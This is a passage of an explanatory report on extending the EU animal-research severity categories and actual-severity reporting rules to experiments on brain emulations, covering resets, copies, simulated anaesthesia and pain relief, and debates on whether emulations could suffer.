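# Cumulative severity assessment for long-running and repeated brain emulation experiments

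## What is a brain emulation experiment, and why would anyone grade its severity?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. Neuroscientists want to experiment on such models by damaging a circuit or giving a simulated drug, observing the result, and starting again. No one has yet fully emulated any animal's brain, though some researchers expect to emulate small ones within about a decade. Experiments on emulations would resemble those that laboratories already perform on mice and fish. For live animals, Directive 2010/63/EU, the European Union's law on animal research, requires researchers to judge how much each procedure will hurt. They must place it in one of four severity categories (non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe) and report afterwards the category that each animal actually reached.

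The Directive protects living animals but not software, so grading an emulation experiment means extending an animal rule by analogy. No published scheme appears to do this, either for a single experiment or for cumulative harm across many. The reason to try is that an emulated mouse might suffer as a real mouse would.

The British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch set out the 3Rs in 1959, and the Directive adopts them. Under the 3Rs, researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, use fewer animals, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. If an emulation can suffer, reduction and refinement apply to it too, even though it seems an ideal replacement for an animal. Researchers need some measure of how bad a procedure is to refine it.

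### Emulation and simulation

Many programs imitate brains without emulating them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, takes its distinction between simulation and emulation from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs, however it works internally. An emulation gives those outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

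Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A modeller can treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, or as a branching cell with many kinds of ion channel. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details a faithful emulation needs. The uncertain ones they list include glial cells, gap junctions and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond). Neuromodulators matter especially for severity because stress, arousal and the body's own pain relief all work through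 them. A model without them might reproduce an animal's flinch but lack whatever makes the flinch unpleasant.

### Runs, instances, snapshots and resets

Neither the Directive nor any guideline defines units for experiments on emulations, so this report has to take its terms from ordinary computing. A *run* is one continuous stretch of an emulation's computation, from start or restart to stop. An *instance* is one running copy of an emulation. A *snapshot* is a saved state from which a run can start again. A *reset* returns the emulation to an earlier snapshot and erases everything that happened since.

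Suppose a laboratory has a snapshot of a healthy emulated mouse. On Monday it runs the emulation, injures a simulated nerve and tests a painkiller for six hours of subjective time (time as it passes for the emulated brain). On Tuesday it resets the emulation and repeats the procedure with a different drug. On Wednesday it repeats the procedure on 200 instances started from the same snapshot, each with its own dose, for six hours each. If every run counts in full, the week totals 202 runs and 1,212 subjective hours with an injured nerve. The snapshot is still healthy and contains no record of the injuries.

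### What exists in 2026

That emulated mouse is a long way off. The table takes its neuron counts from the online edition of the survey, *Research Report* (2025), and its information on wiring maps and models from Zanichelli and colleagues. For the mouse models, it also draws on the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026). A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system that shows each neuron and synapse.

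| Organism | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | predict activity in particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | span the brain and predict responses in feeding and grooming |
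| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | cover single regions, such as a column of 230,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | test whether computers can handle the scale |

Wiring alone does not determine how a brain behaves, and recordings of neural activity lag behind maps of the wiring. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms, but considers emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons possible within the decade. The Allen Institute's article estimates three to eight years for the zebrafish larva and the fly, and a few decades for a human. The Directive protects vertebrates and cephalopods, which includes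 fish larvae once they feed independently but excludes worms and flies. Of the animals that researchers expect to emulate first, only the zebrafish is one whose suffering European law already requires someone to grade.

A demonstration in March 2026 showed how easily an observer can misjudge what a model is doing. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that a complete emulation, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, was controlling a simulated body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. Virtual dust or sugar activates sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's central brain. Every 15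 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a handful of output neurons and uses it to steer controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The visual input is currently "somewhat 'decorative'", and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model only switches on routines that the body model already contains, and that the body's stabilisers can turn even random signals into steps. Validating the brain model would mean checking whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's.

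Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, so a fly's gait does not require a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

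Carboncopies' criticism concerned validation and did not discuss welfare, but it also applies to severity assessment. Assessors judge severity in animals largely by visible signs such as posture, movement, grooming and appetite. Scoring Eon's fly this way would mean scoring the body's controllers. An assessor of emulations would also have to look at the simulated brain activity and have some idea of which activity goes with distress.

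Later projects have not changed this much. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (The Brighter Side of News, September 2026) covers a review led by the University of Warwick, which argues that the limit on copying a living person's brain is how completely scientists can measure it. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, with open questions about its feasibility and use. A model that learns to predict recordings is a simulation in the sense above unless its internal workings also match the brain's.

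### Could an emulation suffer?

No existing brain model is known to feel anything, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave questions of consciousness out of their survey. The ethical discussion predates the models. Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, traces his interest to an evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he was crushing underfoot, but that a complex enough one might deserve concern.

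Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. In the version that Gizmodo quoted, it would perhaps be best to assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as its original. Following this principle does not require believing that an emulated mouse feels pain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer, that no easy proof exists, and that researchers should therefore err on the side of safety, for example by giving virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model. Studies of pain could rarely leave those systems out, which is one reason to expect some experiments at the painful end of the scale.

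Sandberg also argues that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. That argument concerns the person's character and would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing, so it cannot be used to judge how severe a pinch is. Severity can be judged using the argument from research ethics. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which Sandberg suggested that an experiment too painful for a biological animal may be too painful for its emulation, and called for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals. Ethics committees already act without proof of what a mouse feels, relying on its behaviour and on the likeness between its nervous system and a human one. A faithful emulation would share the behaviour and the organisation of the nervous system but not the living tissue.

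Some philosophers think that having a mind depends on the brain's tissue. In *Can Computers Think?*, John Searle attacked the view he called "strong AI", on which the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware. If that were right, he argued, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind, provided it ran the right program. Searle held that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, and that simulating a process does not produce it. A simulated storm, for example, makes nobody wet. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) recounts a narrower objection from Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation suppose.

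Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in the 2000s, also implies a negative answer, but for a different reason. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what the parts do separately. This depends on the machine, not the program it runs. In an ordinary digital processor, each transistor affects only a few others at any step, so the theory implies that even a perfect emulation would feel next to nothing. The same emulation might feel a great deal on a chip whose physical circuits were laid out like a brain, so a severity record would have to state which hardware was used.

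Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by its material, see no such gap. Most of them would still deny that something had a mind if it matched a brain's outputs through a quite different internal process, so the line between simulation and emulation matters morally as well as scientifically. The two sides disagree about whether copying a brain's causal organisation in software is enough to produce a mind. No present experiment settles this, because an emulation that behaved as if in pain would fit both sides' predictions.

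Precaution can also do harm. If emulated animals feel nothing, strict limits on experiments with them could send researchers back to live animals, whose suffering few people doubt. Assessors can account for this by making a severity grade conditional, for example "severe if the emulation feels what the animal would." The Directive has no conditional grades, so adding them would extend the animal system. They would let an ethics committee weigh the doubt about sentience separately from the harm.

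No committee currently has that task. Chomanski quotes the philosopher John Basl's observation that research on artificial consciousness lacks the kind of oversight that protects other research subjects. Chomanski doubts that extending existing law would be enough, because the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most and, according to some scholars, is poorly enforced even for the species it covers.

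### Where the comparison with a laboratory animal breaks down

Even someone who accepts Sandberg's principle cannot apply the animal rules unchanged, because emulations differ from animals in lifespan, reuse and number.

An animal's body limits how long an experiment can last, but an emulation has no such limit because it need not age. It may also run faster than real time. If the speed ratio (subjective time divided by clock time) is 100, one week of computing contains 700 subjective days, roughly the whole life of a laboratory mouse. Current hardware can't yet do this at mammalian scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even real-time simulation at that scale strains current machines, though a single graphics processor can run an insect-sized nervous system. Whether a long run is worse than a short one also depends on what the model can retain. Eon's fly model has almost no learning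 or internal state, so an hour of bad input would do little to make the next hour worse.

A reset removes any history that could be detected by examining the emulation. In animal law, an animal's history affects whether it may be *reused*, meaning used again in a new procedure when a previously unused animal would also have served. A reset changes what the emulation remembers, but the hours before it still took place. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski cites, describe resets differently, writing that whoever controls a simulated world could "change the past by going back to a save point". Sandberg told Live Science that stopping, deleting and restoring emulations "confuses many ethical systems", and he left open whether a human emulation could rightly volunteer for a lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup would replace it.

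Brain emulations can be copied, which has no parallel in animal research, where each additional mouse is a different mouse. The Allen Institute sees the chance to run countless virtual experiments as one of the main attractions of a digital brain. Copies can also leave the laboratory. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how, within weeks, programmers put versions of the fly connectome into video games, trading bots and web browsers, none of which an animal ethics committee would ever see. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical copies in pain amount to more suffering than one, so a laboratory that had to report how many subjects it used and how badly each one fared would have no agreed way to count them.

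## How do the four severity categories and the reporting of actual severity work for animals?

Grading an experiment on an emulated mouse would have to start from the rules for real mice, which come from the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). Its Annex VIII, *Severity Classification of Procedures*, defines the four categories, lists the factors that assessors must consider, and gives examples of mild, moderate and severe procedures. A *procedure* is any use of an animal for science or teaching that may hurt it at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. A procedure can have many steps, and the grade applies to all of them together. For example, researchers might anaesthetise a mouse, injure a nerve, give a painkiller and then test how the mouse reacts to touch, all as one procedure with one grade.

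### The four categories

*Non-recovery* covers procedures done entirely under general anaesthesia, from which the animal never wakes. The other three categories form a scale. A procedure is *mild* if it is likely to cause mild pain, suffering or distress for a short time, or if it does not significantly impair the animals' well-being or general condition. It is *moderate* if it is likely to cause moderate pain for a short time or mild pain for a long time, or if it moderately impairs their condition. It is *severe* if it is likely to cause severe pain, or moderate pain for a long time, or if it severely impairs their condition.

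The parts of these definitions that concern pain, suffering and distress combine intensity with duration:

| Intensity | Short-term | Long-lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | mild | moderate |
| Moderate | moderate | severe |
| Severe | severe | severe, and forbidden if nothing can relieve it |

Long duration raises the severity category by only one step. Mild pain is classed as moderate whether it lasts a month or a year, unless the longer duration also harms the animal's general condition. Severe is the highest category, so an hour of severe pain and a month of it are classed the same.

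Annex VIII's examples of mild procedures include ear biopsies, ordinary injections and brain scans under sedation. Leaving an adult rat without food for 48 hours is moderate, and so is opening the skull if the animal receives effective pain relief. The severe examples include electric shocks that the animal cannot escape, swimming to exhaustion, and breeding animals with Huntington's disease. The assessor must also consider the animal's species, age and training, the pain relief it will get, and any humane end-points, which are rules for stopping an experiment before suffering passes a set level. Annex VIII also lists "cumulative suffering within a procedure" as a factor, but gives no method for working it out.

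The definitions closely follow, almost word for word, those proposed by experts at a two-day meeting in Brussels and published in the European Commission's *Expert working group on severity classification of scientific procedures performed on animals* (2009). The experts came from industry, research bodies, animal protection groups and national governments. They warned that an animal's pain often can't be measured objectively, and that much of the grading would depend on professional judgement.

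### How long is "long-lasting"?

Annex VIII does not define "long-lasting" in days, and its examples give durations only for particular situations. Keeping an animal in a metabolic cage (a small cage for collecting urine and faeces) is mild if it lasts less than 24 hours, and moderate if it lasts up to five days and moderately restricts movement. The European Commission's *Working document on a severity assessment framework* (2012), which the national authorities endorsed, gives no number of days either. It notes that duration is linked with intensity, and therefore with severity, but leaves the judgement to the assessor. It is guidance and is not legally binding.

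The British Home Office gave more precise limits in its *Advisory notes on recording and reporting the actual severity of regulated procedures* (2014), issued while EU law still applied in the United Kingdom.

| What the animal goes through | Usually moderate | Usually severe |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | a test of up to three hours that does not cause distress | licking an injected paw for more than three hours without improvement |
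| Obvious illness, such as a hunched posture and unwillingness to move | staff notice promptly and kill the animal at once | more than 24 hours |
| Seizures of the whole body | short, with the animal normal in between | longer than an hour |
| Paralysed hind legs in rats and mice | under 24 hours, if the animal can still get around the cage | more than a day |
| Loss of 15 to 20 per cent of body weight | over several days | within 24 to 48 hours |

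The limit therefore depends on what the animal is suffering from. Strong pain counts as long-lasting within hours, whereas an animal may take three or four days to recover from surgery and still be classed as moderate if its pain relief works. Weight loss is treated as more severe when it happens faster, because rapid loss suggests dehydration. These numbers come from one country's guidance, and an assessor elsewhere in Europe could lawfully choose others.

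### The limit on suffering that nothing can relieve

Article 15(2) forbids any procedure involving severe pain or distress that will probably be "long-lasting" and cannot be relieved, even if there is a good scientific reason for it. The preamble justifies this on ethical grounds, holding that there should be an upper limit on what people may put animals through. The ban does not cover brief severe pain, or lasting severe pain that drugs can ease, but an authority can still refuse such an experiment on other grounds.

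An exception, the *safeguard clause* in Article 55(3), allows an EU government to permit a forbidden procedure provisionally for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons. The government must immediately inform the Commission and the other Member States and submit its evidence. The Commission must put the case to a committee within 30 days, and then either authorise the measure for a fixed period or order the government to withdraw it. A government may decide never to use the exception for monkeys and other non-human primates.

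The prohibition therefore depends on the same undefined word, "long-lasting". In *Classification and reporting of severity experienced by animals used in scientific procedures* (2018), Smith, Anderson and colleagues, a working group of European laboratory-animal scientists and veterinarians, wrote that consistent grading between countries is especially important for the safeguard clause.

### Prediction, reporting and review

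The Directive imposes three duties that people often confuse. One, under Article 15, is to predict severity. Researchers propose a severity category for each procedure when they apply for permission, and the authority evaluating the project assigns one. This *prospective severity* reflects the worst effects likely in any individual animal once researchers have applied every suitable refinement. If one mouse in fifty will probably become gravely ill, the procedure is severe, even if the other forty-nine do well.

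Article 54 requires governments to publish annual statistics that include the *actual severity* of procedures, meaning the category that fits what each animal went through. The preamble states that these reports should use the severity the animal experienced, not the predicted severity. An animal that takes part in two separate procedures gets two grades.

In a *retrospective assessment* under Article 39, the authority looks back on a whole project and judges whether it achieved its objectives, how much harm it did, and what others can learn from it about replacing, reducing or refining the use of animals. The European Union requires this review for every project that uses non-human primates or includes a severe procedure. Governments may exempt projects whose procedures are all mild or non-recovery. For the rest, the authority decides whether to require a review when it evaluates the application.

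Actual severity reporting and retrospective assessment are easy to confuse because both look back. *Severity Classification of Laboratory Animal Procedures in Two Belgian Academic Institutions* (De Vleeschauwer, Lambaerts and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses "retrospective" severity as another term for actual severity. A retrospective assessment judges the project and does not give any animal a new grade. A project with 500 mildly affected mice would produce 500 actual severity grades and perhaps no retrospective assessment.

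### How an assessor decides actual severity

The Home Office notes describe how to turn one animal's records into a single grade. The project licence holder is responsible for the result. The assessor, usually the researcher who carried out the work, must know the species and take advice from care staff or a veterinarian.

The assessor rates severity only by what the individual animal experienced, and so begins by ignoring the predicted category. An animal in a procedure that the authority classed as moderate may have suffered mildly, moderately or severely.

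Next, the assessor works out which harms belong to the procedure. Unintended harms from equipment failures, wrong doses and infections around an implant all count. The stress of transport beforehand does not count, nor does an ear notch that staff cut to identify the animal, even if the laboratory later uses the tissue for genetic testing. If a heating failure in the building harms an animal and the assessor cannot separate its effects from those of the experiment, the assessor reports the total harm.

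The assessor then reports the highest severity the animal reached, not its average or its condition at the end. This may be called the *peak rule*. It stops a laboratory from lowering the grade by averaging an afternoon of intense suffering with three weeks of little suffering, or from calling a procedure mild because the animal recovered. The Commission's 2012 document gives the same rule for the whole EU and adds that grades are not simply summed, so several mild steps do not automatically make a moderate procedure. However, the Home Office tells assessors to choose a category above the peak when lesser harms have accumulated or continued for a long time.

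The British notes, unlike the Directive, also have a *sub-threshold* grade for animals that suffered less than they would have from a needle. It might apply to mice that ate a drug in their food and showed no ill effects, or to genetically altered mice that turned out healthy.

Finally, when information is missing, the assessor must assume the highest severity that is reasonably likely. If a technician finds a mouse dead and there is no evidence of how much it suffered, the grade is severe. The assessor can use a lower grade if the records or a post-mortem examination show that it probably died without much suffering. The European Commission similarly treats such deaths as severe unless someone can make an informed decision that they were not.

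A missed examination can also raise an animal's grade from moderate to severe. If nobody examined the animal carefully within the previous 24 hours, the assessor must treat any signs of illness as more than 24 hours old, unless there is good reason to believe they began later, and obvious illness is graded as severe after 24 hours.

The notes end with an example in which all these rules operate together. Researchers give animals a changed diet and a series of injections into the abdomen, and they expect nothing worse than the brief pain of the needle, so the predicted category is mild. The actual grades turn out as follows:

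- Animals that receive no injections and are unaffected by the diet are sub-threshold.
- Most of the injected animals feel only the needle and are mild.
- Some are unwell for two or three days after some injections but recover, and they are moderate.
- Some show more pain with each injection and become withdrawn for hours, and they are also moderate.
- One develops peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining, and is so ill that staff have to kill it. It is severe.
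- One seemed fine the day before, but nobody had looked at it since, and staff find it dead. It is severe too.

Under a single prediction of "mild", animals have experienced every grade of actual severity from sub-threshold to severe, so readers can learn little from the prediction alone about how much the experiment harmed them.

### What the European figures show

The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (March 2026) covers the EU and Norway in 2023. It counts uses, so an animal that takes part in two procedures appears twice. The 8,076,595 uses included about 102,000 reuses. The figures exclude animals used only to create or maintain genetically altered lines.

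| Actual severity | Uses in 2023 | Share in 2023 | Share in 2022 | Share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4,192,231 | 51.9% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Moderate | 2,930,132 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% |
| Severe | 703,461 | 8.7% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Non-recovery | 250,771 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.8% |

The mild row is labelled "up to and including" mild. In its briefing for the experts of 2009, the Commission explained that this wording lets the statistics include animals that might have suffered but did not. The 51.9 per cent in this row therefore includes both animals that felt mild pain and animals that felt less pain than a needle prick causes. The size of each group is unclear, but the number of animals below the needle threshold is probably not small. In the British figures for 2020 that De Vleeschauwer and colleagues reproduce, the four categories add up to only 86 per cent, most likely because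 Britain counts sub-threshold uses separately.

Severe uses fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, from about 976,000 to about 703,000, while the total number of uses fell by 10 per cent. Gentler methods may explain some of that fall, but the mix of experiments also changed. The European Commission notes that severity depends on the type of use, so it advises against comparing countries. In the production of antibodies by growing tumour cells in the abdomens of mice, 95.1 per cent of uses were severe, compared with 0.1 per cent in higher education. In basic research on the nervous system, the field that would gain most directly from brain emulations, 13.9 per cent of uses were severe, or 88,292 uses.

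### How consistently do institutions assign the categories?

The statistics can only be as accurate as the grades they are based on, and there are good reasons to think that different people grade the same experiment differently. Smith and colleagues reported a widespread concern among scientists that Annex VIII's examples do not explain why a procedure belongs in its category. Some important fields, including pain research, have no examples. Without further guidance, they expected "considerable differences" in grading, which could mislead the public and lead laboratories to reuse animals that had already suffered too much. They also pointed out that the same pain experiment can fall into two different categories depending on how well researchers refine it. Such differences are legitimate, but they make grades harder to compare.

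In the Belgian study, KU Leuven and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel tried to agree on severity grades, starting from 673 technical procedures in 14 species, taken from 804 approved projects. Their veterinarians and ethics committees found that existing guidelines conflict. Feeding an animal through a tube into the stomach is mild in the Directive but moderate in the Swiss guidelines. A single injection under the skin is mild in the British guidelines but below the threshold in the Swiss ones. The Belgian list also conflicts with the Home Office's grading of the writhing test, in which an irritant makes the animal's abdomen cramp. The list always grades the test as severe, whereas the Home Office allows a moderate grade if it lasts no more than three hours and does not cause distress.

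The two universities usually reached consensus easily, and they replaced vague phrases with fixed limits wherever they could. For example, restraining an awake animal for a scan changes from mild to moderate after one hour. But the study did not test whether two assessors working separately would give the same animal the same grade, and easy consensus among colleagues who discuss each case is not evidence that they would. The list also assumes that a trained person performs each procedure once. The universities left out cumulative scores because too many things vary between experiments, such as how often researchers repeat a procedure and how long they wait in between.

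National figures also differ widely. In 2020, according to the same study, France reported 13.7 per cent of uses as severe and Germany 3.8 per cent. It is unclear from these numbers how much of the gap comes from different research and how much from different grading. De Vleeschauwer and colleagues suspect both, and describe classification as "often mostly subjective". Norecopa's *Severity Classification*, a guide from Norway's platform for alternatives to animal experiments, says that even experts often judge the same procedures very differently.

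All this suggests treating a severity category as a rough judgement that could easily have been one step higher or lower. A scheme for emulations that used the same categories would have this uncertainty as well as any of its own.

### Which animals the law covers

The Directive covers live non-human vertebrates, including mammal foetuses from the last third of their development, and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. Lawmakers included cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. The Directive does not require severity grading for experiments on living flies or worms.

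Because emulations are outside the Directive, no one has to predict or report the severity of experiments on them, and the limit on severe suffering that cannot be relieved does not protect them. If anything, the law favours using emulations, because Article 4 requires researchers to use scientifically satisfactory methods without live animals wherever possible, and a good enough emulation would presumably qualify.

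The animal system has one precedent for grading a subject whose capacity to suffer is in doubt. The Home Office allows a lower grade for animals that are probably less sentient than adult mammals. A procedure that would be moderate or severe in an adult rat may be mild in a rat less than five days old, because the nerve pathways for pain and awareness have probably not yet developed. The Home Office also considers it reasonable to call an animal's suffering sub-threshold if the animal is never conscious. This approach lowers the grade to account for doubt about sentience. That doubt is much greater for emulations, so the same approach would put almost every experiment at the bottom of the scale. A conditional grade, such as "severe if the emulation feels what the animal would", keeps the possible harm visible.

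Bringing emulations under the Directive would take new legislation. Article 50 lets the European Commission update the examples in Annex VIII unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It does not let the Commission change the definitions of the four categories, the criteria for assigning them, or the list of protected animals.

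## How would each severity category apply to an emulation?

The criteria below extend the animal rules to emulations by analogy. They have no legal force, and neither the Directive nor any guideline describes a mild or severe emulation run. Each grade applies only if the emulation feels what the animal would.

### Non-recovery

A run would count as non-recovery only if the emulation were never awake during it. Researchers could try to ensure this by simulating an anaesthetic or switching off the circuits that keep the brain awake.

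Simulating the anaesthetic takes a fairly detailed model. Gases such as isoflurane act on receptors and ion channels, mostly by strengthening inhibition between neurons. If the model includes those receptors, the researcher can reproduce the drug's effect by changing how the receptors respond throughout the brain. If it treats each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, the researcher can only imitate the outcome, for instance by making every neuron harder to excite, which may leave the emulation in a state that no drug produces.

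Someone would then have to check that the simulated anaesthetic worked. Veterinarians pinch an animal's toe and see whether it pulls the foot away. The same test works on an emulation with a simulated body, but it isn't enough, because silencing only the neurons that drive the muscles would leave the body limp and the brain fully awake. Paralysing drugs can do this to live animals, so Article 14 of the European Union's Directive forbids giving an animal any drug that stops it showing pain unless it also has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. For an emulation, the researcher could compare activity across the whole brain with recordings from anaesthetised mice.

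Switching off circuits is easier than simulating a drug. Injuries to the arousal centres of the brainstem can put people into a coma, and a programmer could disable the same centres in a model without changing anything else. But scientists disagree about which circuits consciousness needs, so a run with disabled circuits would be weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a faithful simulation of a drug whose effects on living mice are well known.

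Some models, such as a single column of visual cortex, are too partial to support any experience. The Home Office considers a never-conscious animal's suffering sub-threshold, and that category fits these models better than non-recovery, which presupposes a subject that could have been awake. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggested two signs that an emulation lacks consciousness. One is electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would mean that the simulation was not close at all. The other is the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, which he found more worrying. Seizures would not make a run non-recovery, however. The Home Office grades a seizure from which an animal never regains consciousness as moderate or even mild, because the animal was awake when it began.

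Deleting an instance at the end of an experiment does not make the experiment non-recovery. When an animal dies unexpectedly under anaesthetic, the British notes allow the non-recovery grade only if no regulated procedure came before the anaesthetic. If an emulated mouse spends an hour awake with an injured nerve before the laboratory anaesthetises and deletes it, the hour awake determines the grade. The notes also rule out non-recovery for genetically altered animals with a harmful trait, because being born and kept with that trait is already a procedure. By analogy, an emulation that has been awake with a painful defect could not be graded non-recovery, however deeply it is anaesthetised during surgery.

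A researcher could anaesthetise one emulated mouse, save a snapshot, and start every later operation from it, a refinement that is not possible with live animals. Each run would begin and end with the mouse unconscious. Only the original instance would go through induction of anaesthesia, which Annex VIII classifies as mild.

### Simulated pain relief

Sandberg told Ars Technica that the virtual painkillers he proposes might work far better than real ones: "You literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." A programmer can remove one signal and leave the rest alone, without the side effects of a drug that spreads through the body.

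Choosing which signals to remove is difficult. When something pinches a mouse's tail, signals travel from the nerve endings through the spinal cord to the brain, where partly separate circuits register the injury's location and its unpleasantness. Blocking the signals at the tail would work like a local anaesthetic, but it might do little for a mouse with nerve damage, since the damaged nerve and the spinal cord can generate pain signals on their own. Blocking signals after the brain has registered the unpleasantness but before it triggers squealing or licking would hide the pain without relieving it. An emulation's records would therefore need to state which signals the researcher removed and why removing them should prevent the pain.

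Under Article 1 of the European Union's Directive, an experiment on an animal stays within scope even if anaesthesia or painkillers remove all the suffering. By the same reasoning, an emulation with simulated pain relief would still need a severity grade, though probably a low one. The assessor would also have to consider suffering other than pain. According to Ars Technica's article, bypassing the pain centres solves the problem only if pain is the only way an animal can suffer, and an emulated mouse might still be frightened, hungry or alone.

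The predicted category is the one expected after researchers have applied every suitable refinement. Article 14 requires pain relief after surgery wherever it is compatible with the experiment's purpose, and the Home Office says that major surgery without pain relief is always severe. Simulated pain relief would be easy to provide, so a laboratory studying an emulated mouse's memory after brain surgery would have little excuse for omitting it.

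Pain research is harder to refine in this way. In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, the site's editor, Michael Cook, imagines researchers testing a drug's side effects on an emulated hamster and concludes that the software would be useful only as long as it could suffer. But the researchers need only the processes that cause pain behaviour, and Searle would say that these can occur in software without any feeling. For a functionalist, a model that reproduced all of them would be in pain, so researchers could prevent the pain only by removing processes the experiment was meant to study.

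### Signs of mild, moderate and severe suffering

The Home Office describes the three grades by how far an animal departs from its normal state. The animal returns to normal almost at once after each step of a mild procedure. A moderate procedure causes a disturbance that trained staff can easily detect, but the animal mostly continues to eat, drink and behave normally. A severe procedure causes a major departure from normal health, and the grade would usually include "any state that a person would find difficult to tolerate".

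An emulation's normal state should be easier to establish than an animal's. A researcher can start two instances from the same snapshot, injure one, and use the other to see how the same mouse would have behaved without the injury. No living control animal can provide this comparison. Random variation would make even two uninjured runs differ somewhat, so the researcher would need to know by how much.

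The European Commission's 2012 guidance groups the signs of suffering under appearance, body functions, environment and behaviour. It also lets assessors use data that they cannot see at the cage, such as heart rate or blood chemistry, so recordings of brain activity would fit the same framework. How much each sign is worth depends on what the modellers included:

| Sign in a living mouse | What the run must include | What could mislead the assessor |
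|---|---|---|
| Hunched posture, reluctance to move | a body that the emulated brain controls | separate body controllers may produce the posture |
| Licking an injured paw | pain signals from the body, and movement | a reflex may produce licking without unpleasantness |
| Building no nest, avoiding other mice | nesting material and other mice | an empty environment prevents both behaviours |
| Weight loss | feeding, digestion and energy use | a fixed weight looks like good health |
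| Raised stress hormones or heart rate | glands and heart, and their effects on the brain | a formula may supply values that the brain never influences |
| Activity in circuits linked to pain | those circuits, in enough detail | the same activity may not come with the same feeling |

Weight loss is among the most useful signs of suffering in animals, but it would be among the first to be left out of emulations, because a modeller interested in the brain has little reason to simulate digestion. The Home Office warns that animals can suffer significantly without losing weight, so a stable weight is weak evidence that even a living mouse is not suffering, and it is no evidence in an emulation whose weight is fixed.

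In a pain study on an emulation without a body, the British rule of assuming the worst when information is missing would probably classify every run as severe until recordings of brain activity gave reason to think otherwise. Laboratories could avoid this by modelling the body.

For the emulated mouse with the injured nerve, direct access to the brain could improve on the animal rules. The Home Office says that many such injuries in living animals cause allodynia, in which a light touch hurts, rather than constant pain. If staff can tell the injured animals from healthy ones only by running pain tests, the grade is moderate. Animals that show obvious pain for a prolonged period without improvement are graded severe. Staff rely on visible signs because they can't see whether the pain continues when nothing touches the paw. In an emulation, an assessor could look for pain-related activity while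 the mouse rests. If that activity continues for hours, the case for a severe grade is strong, even if the simulated mouse walks normally.

Some of Annex VIII's criteria concern the experiment itself and can be applied without a body. The European Union's examples class brief unpleasant stimuli that the animal can avoid as mild, inescapable stimuli that cause moderate distress as moderate, and inescapable electric shocks as severe. Modellers often give a brain model a fixed sequence of inputs that its responses cannot change. An emulation run this way could do nothing to stop an unpleasant stimulus, so every such stimulus would be inescapable. A researcher could often lower the severity, without changing the stimulus, by letting the emulation's movements affect its inputs.

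### Does a complete recording measure suffering?

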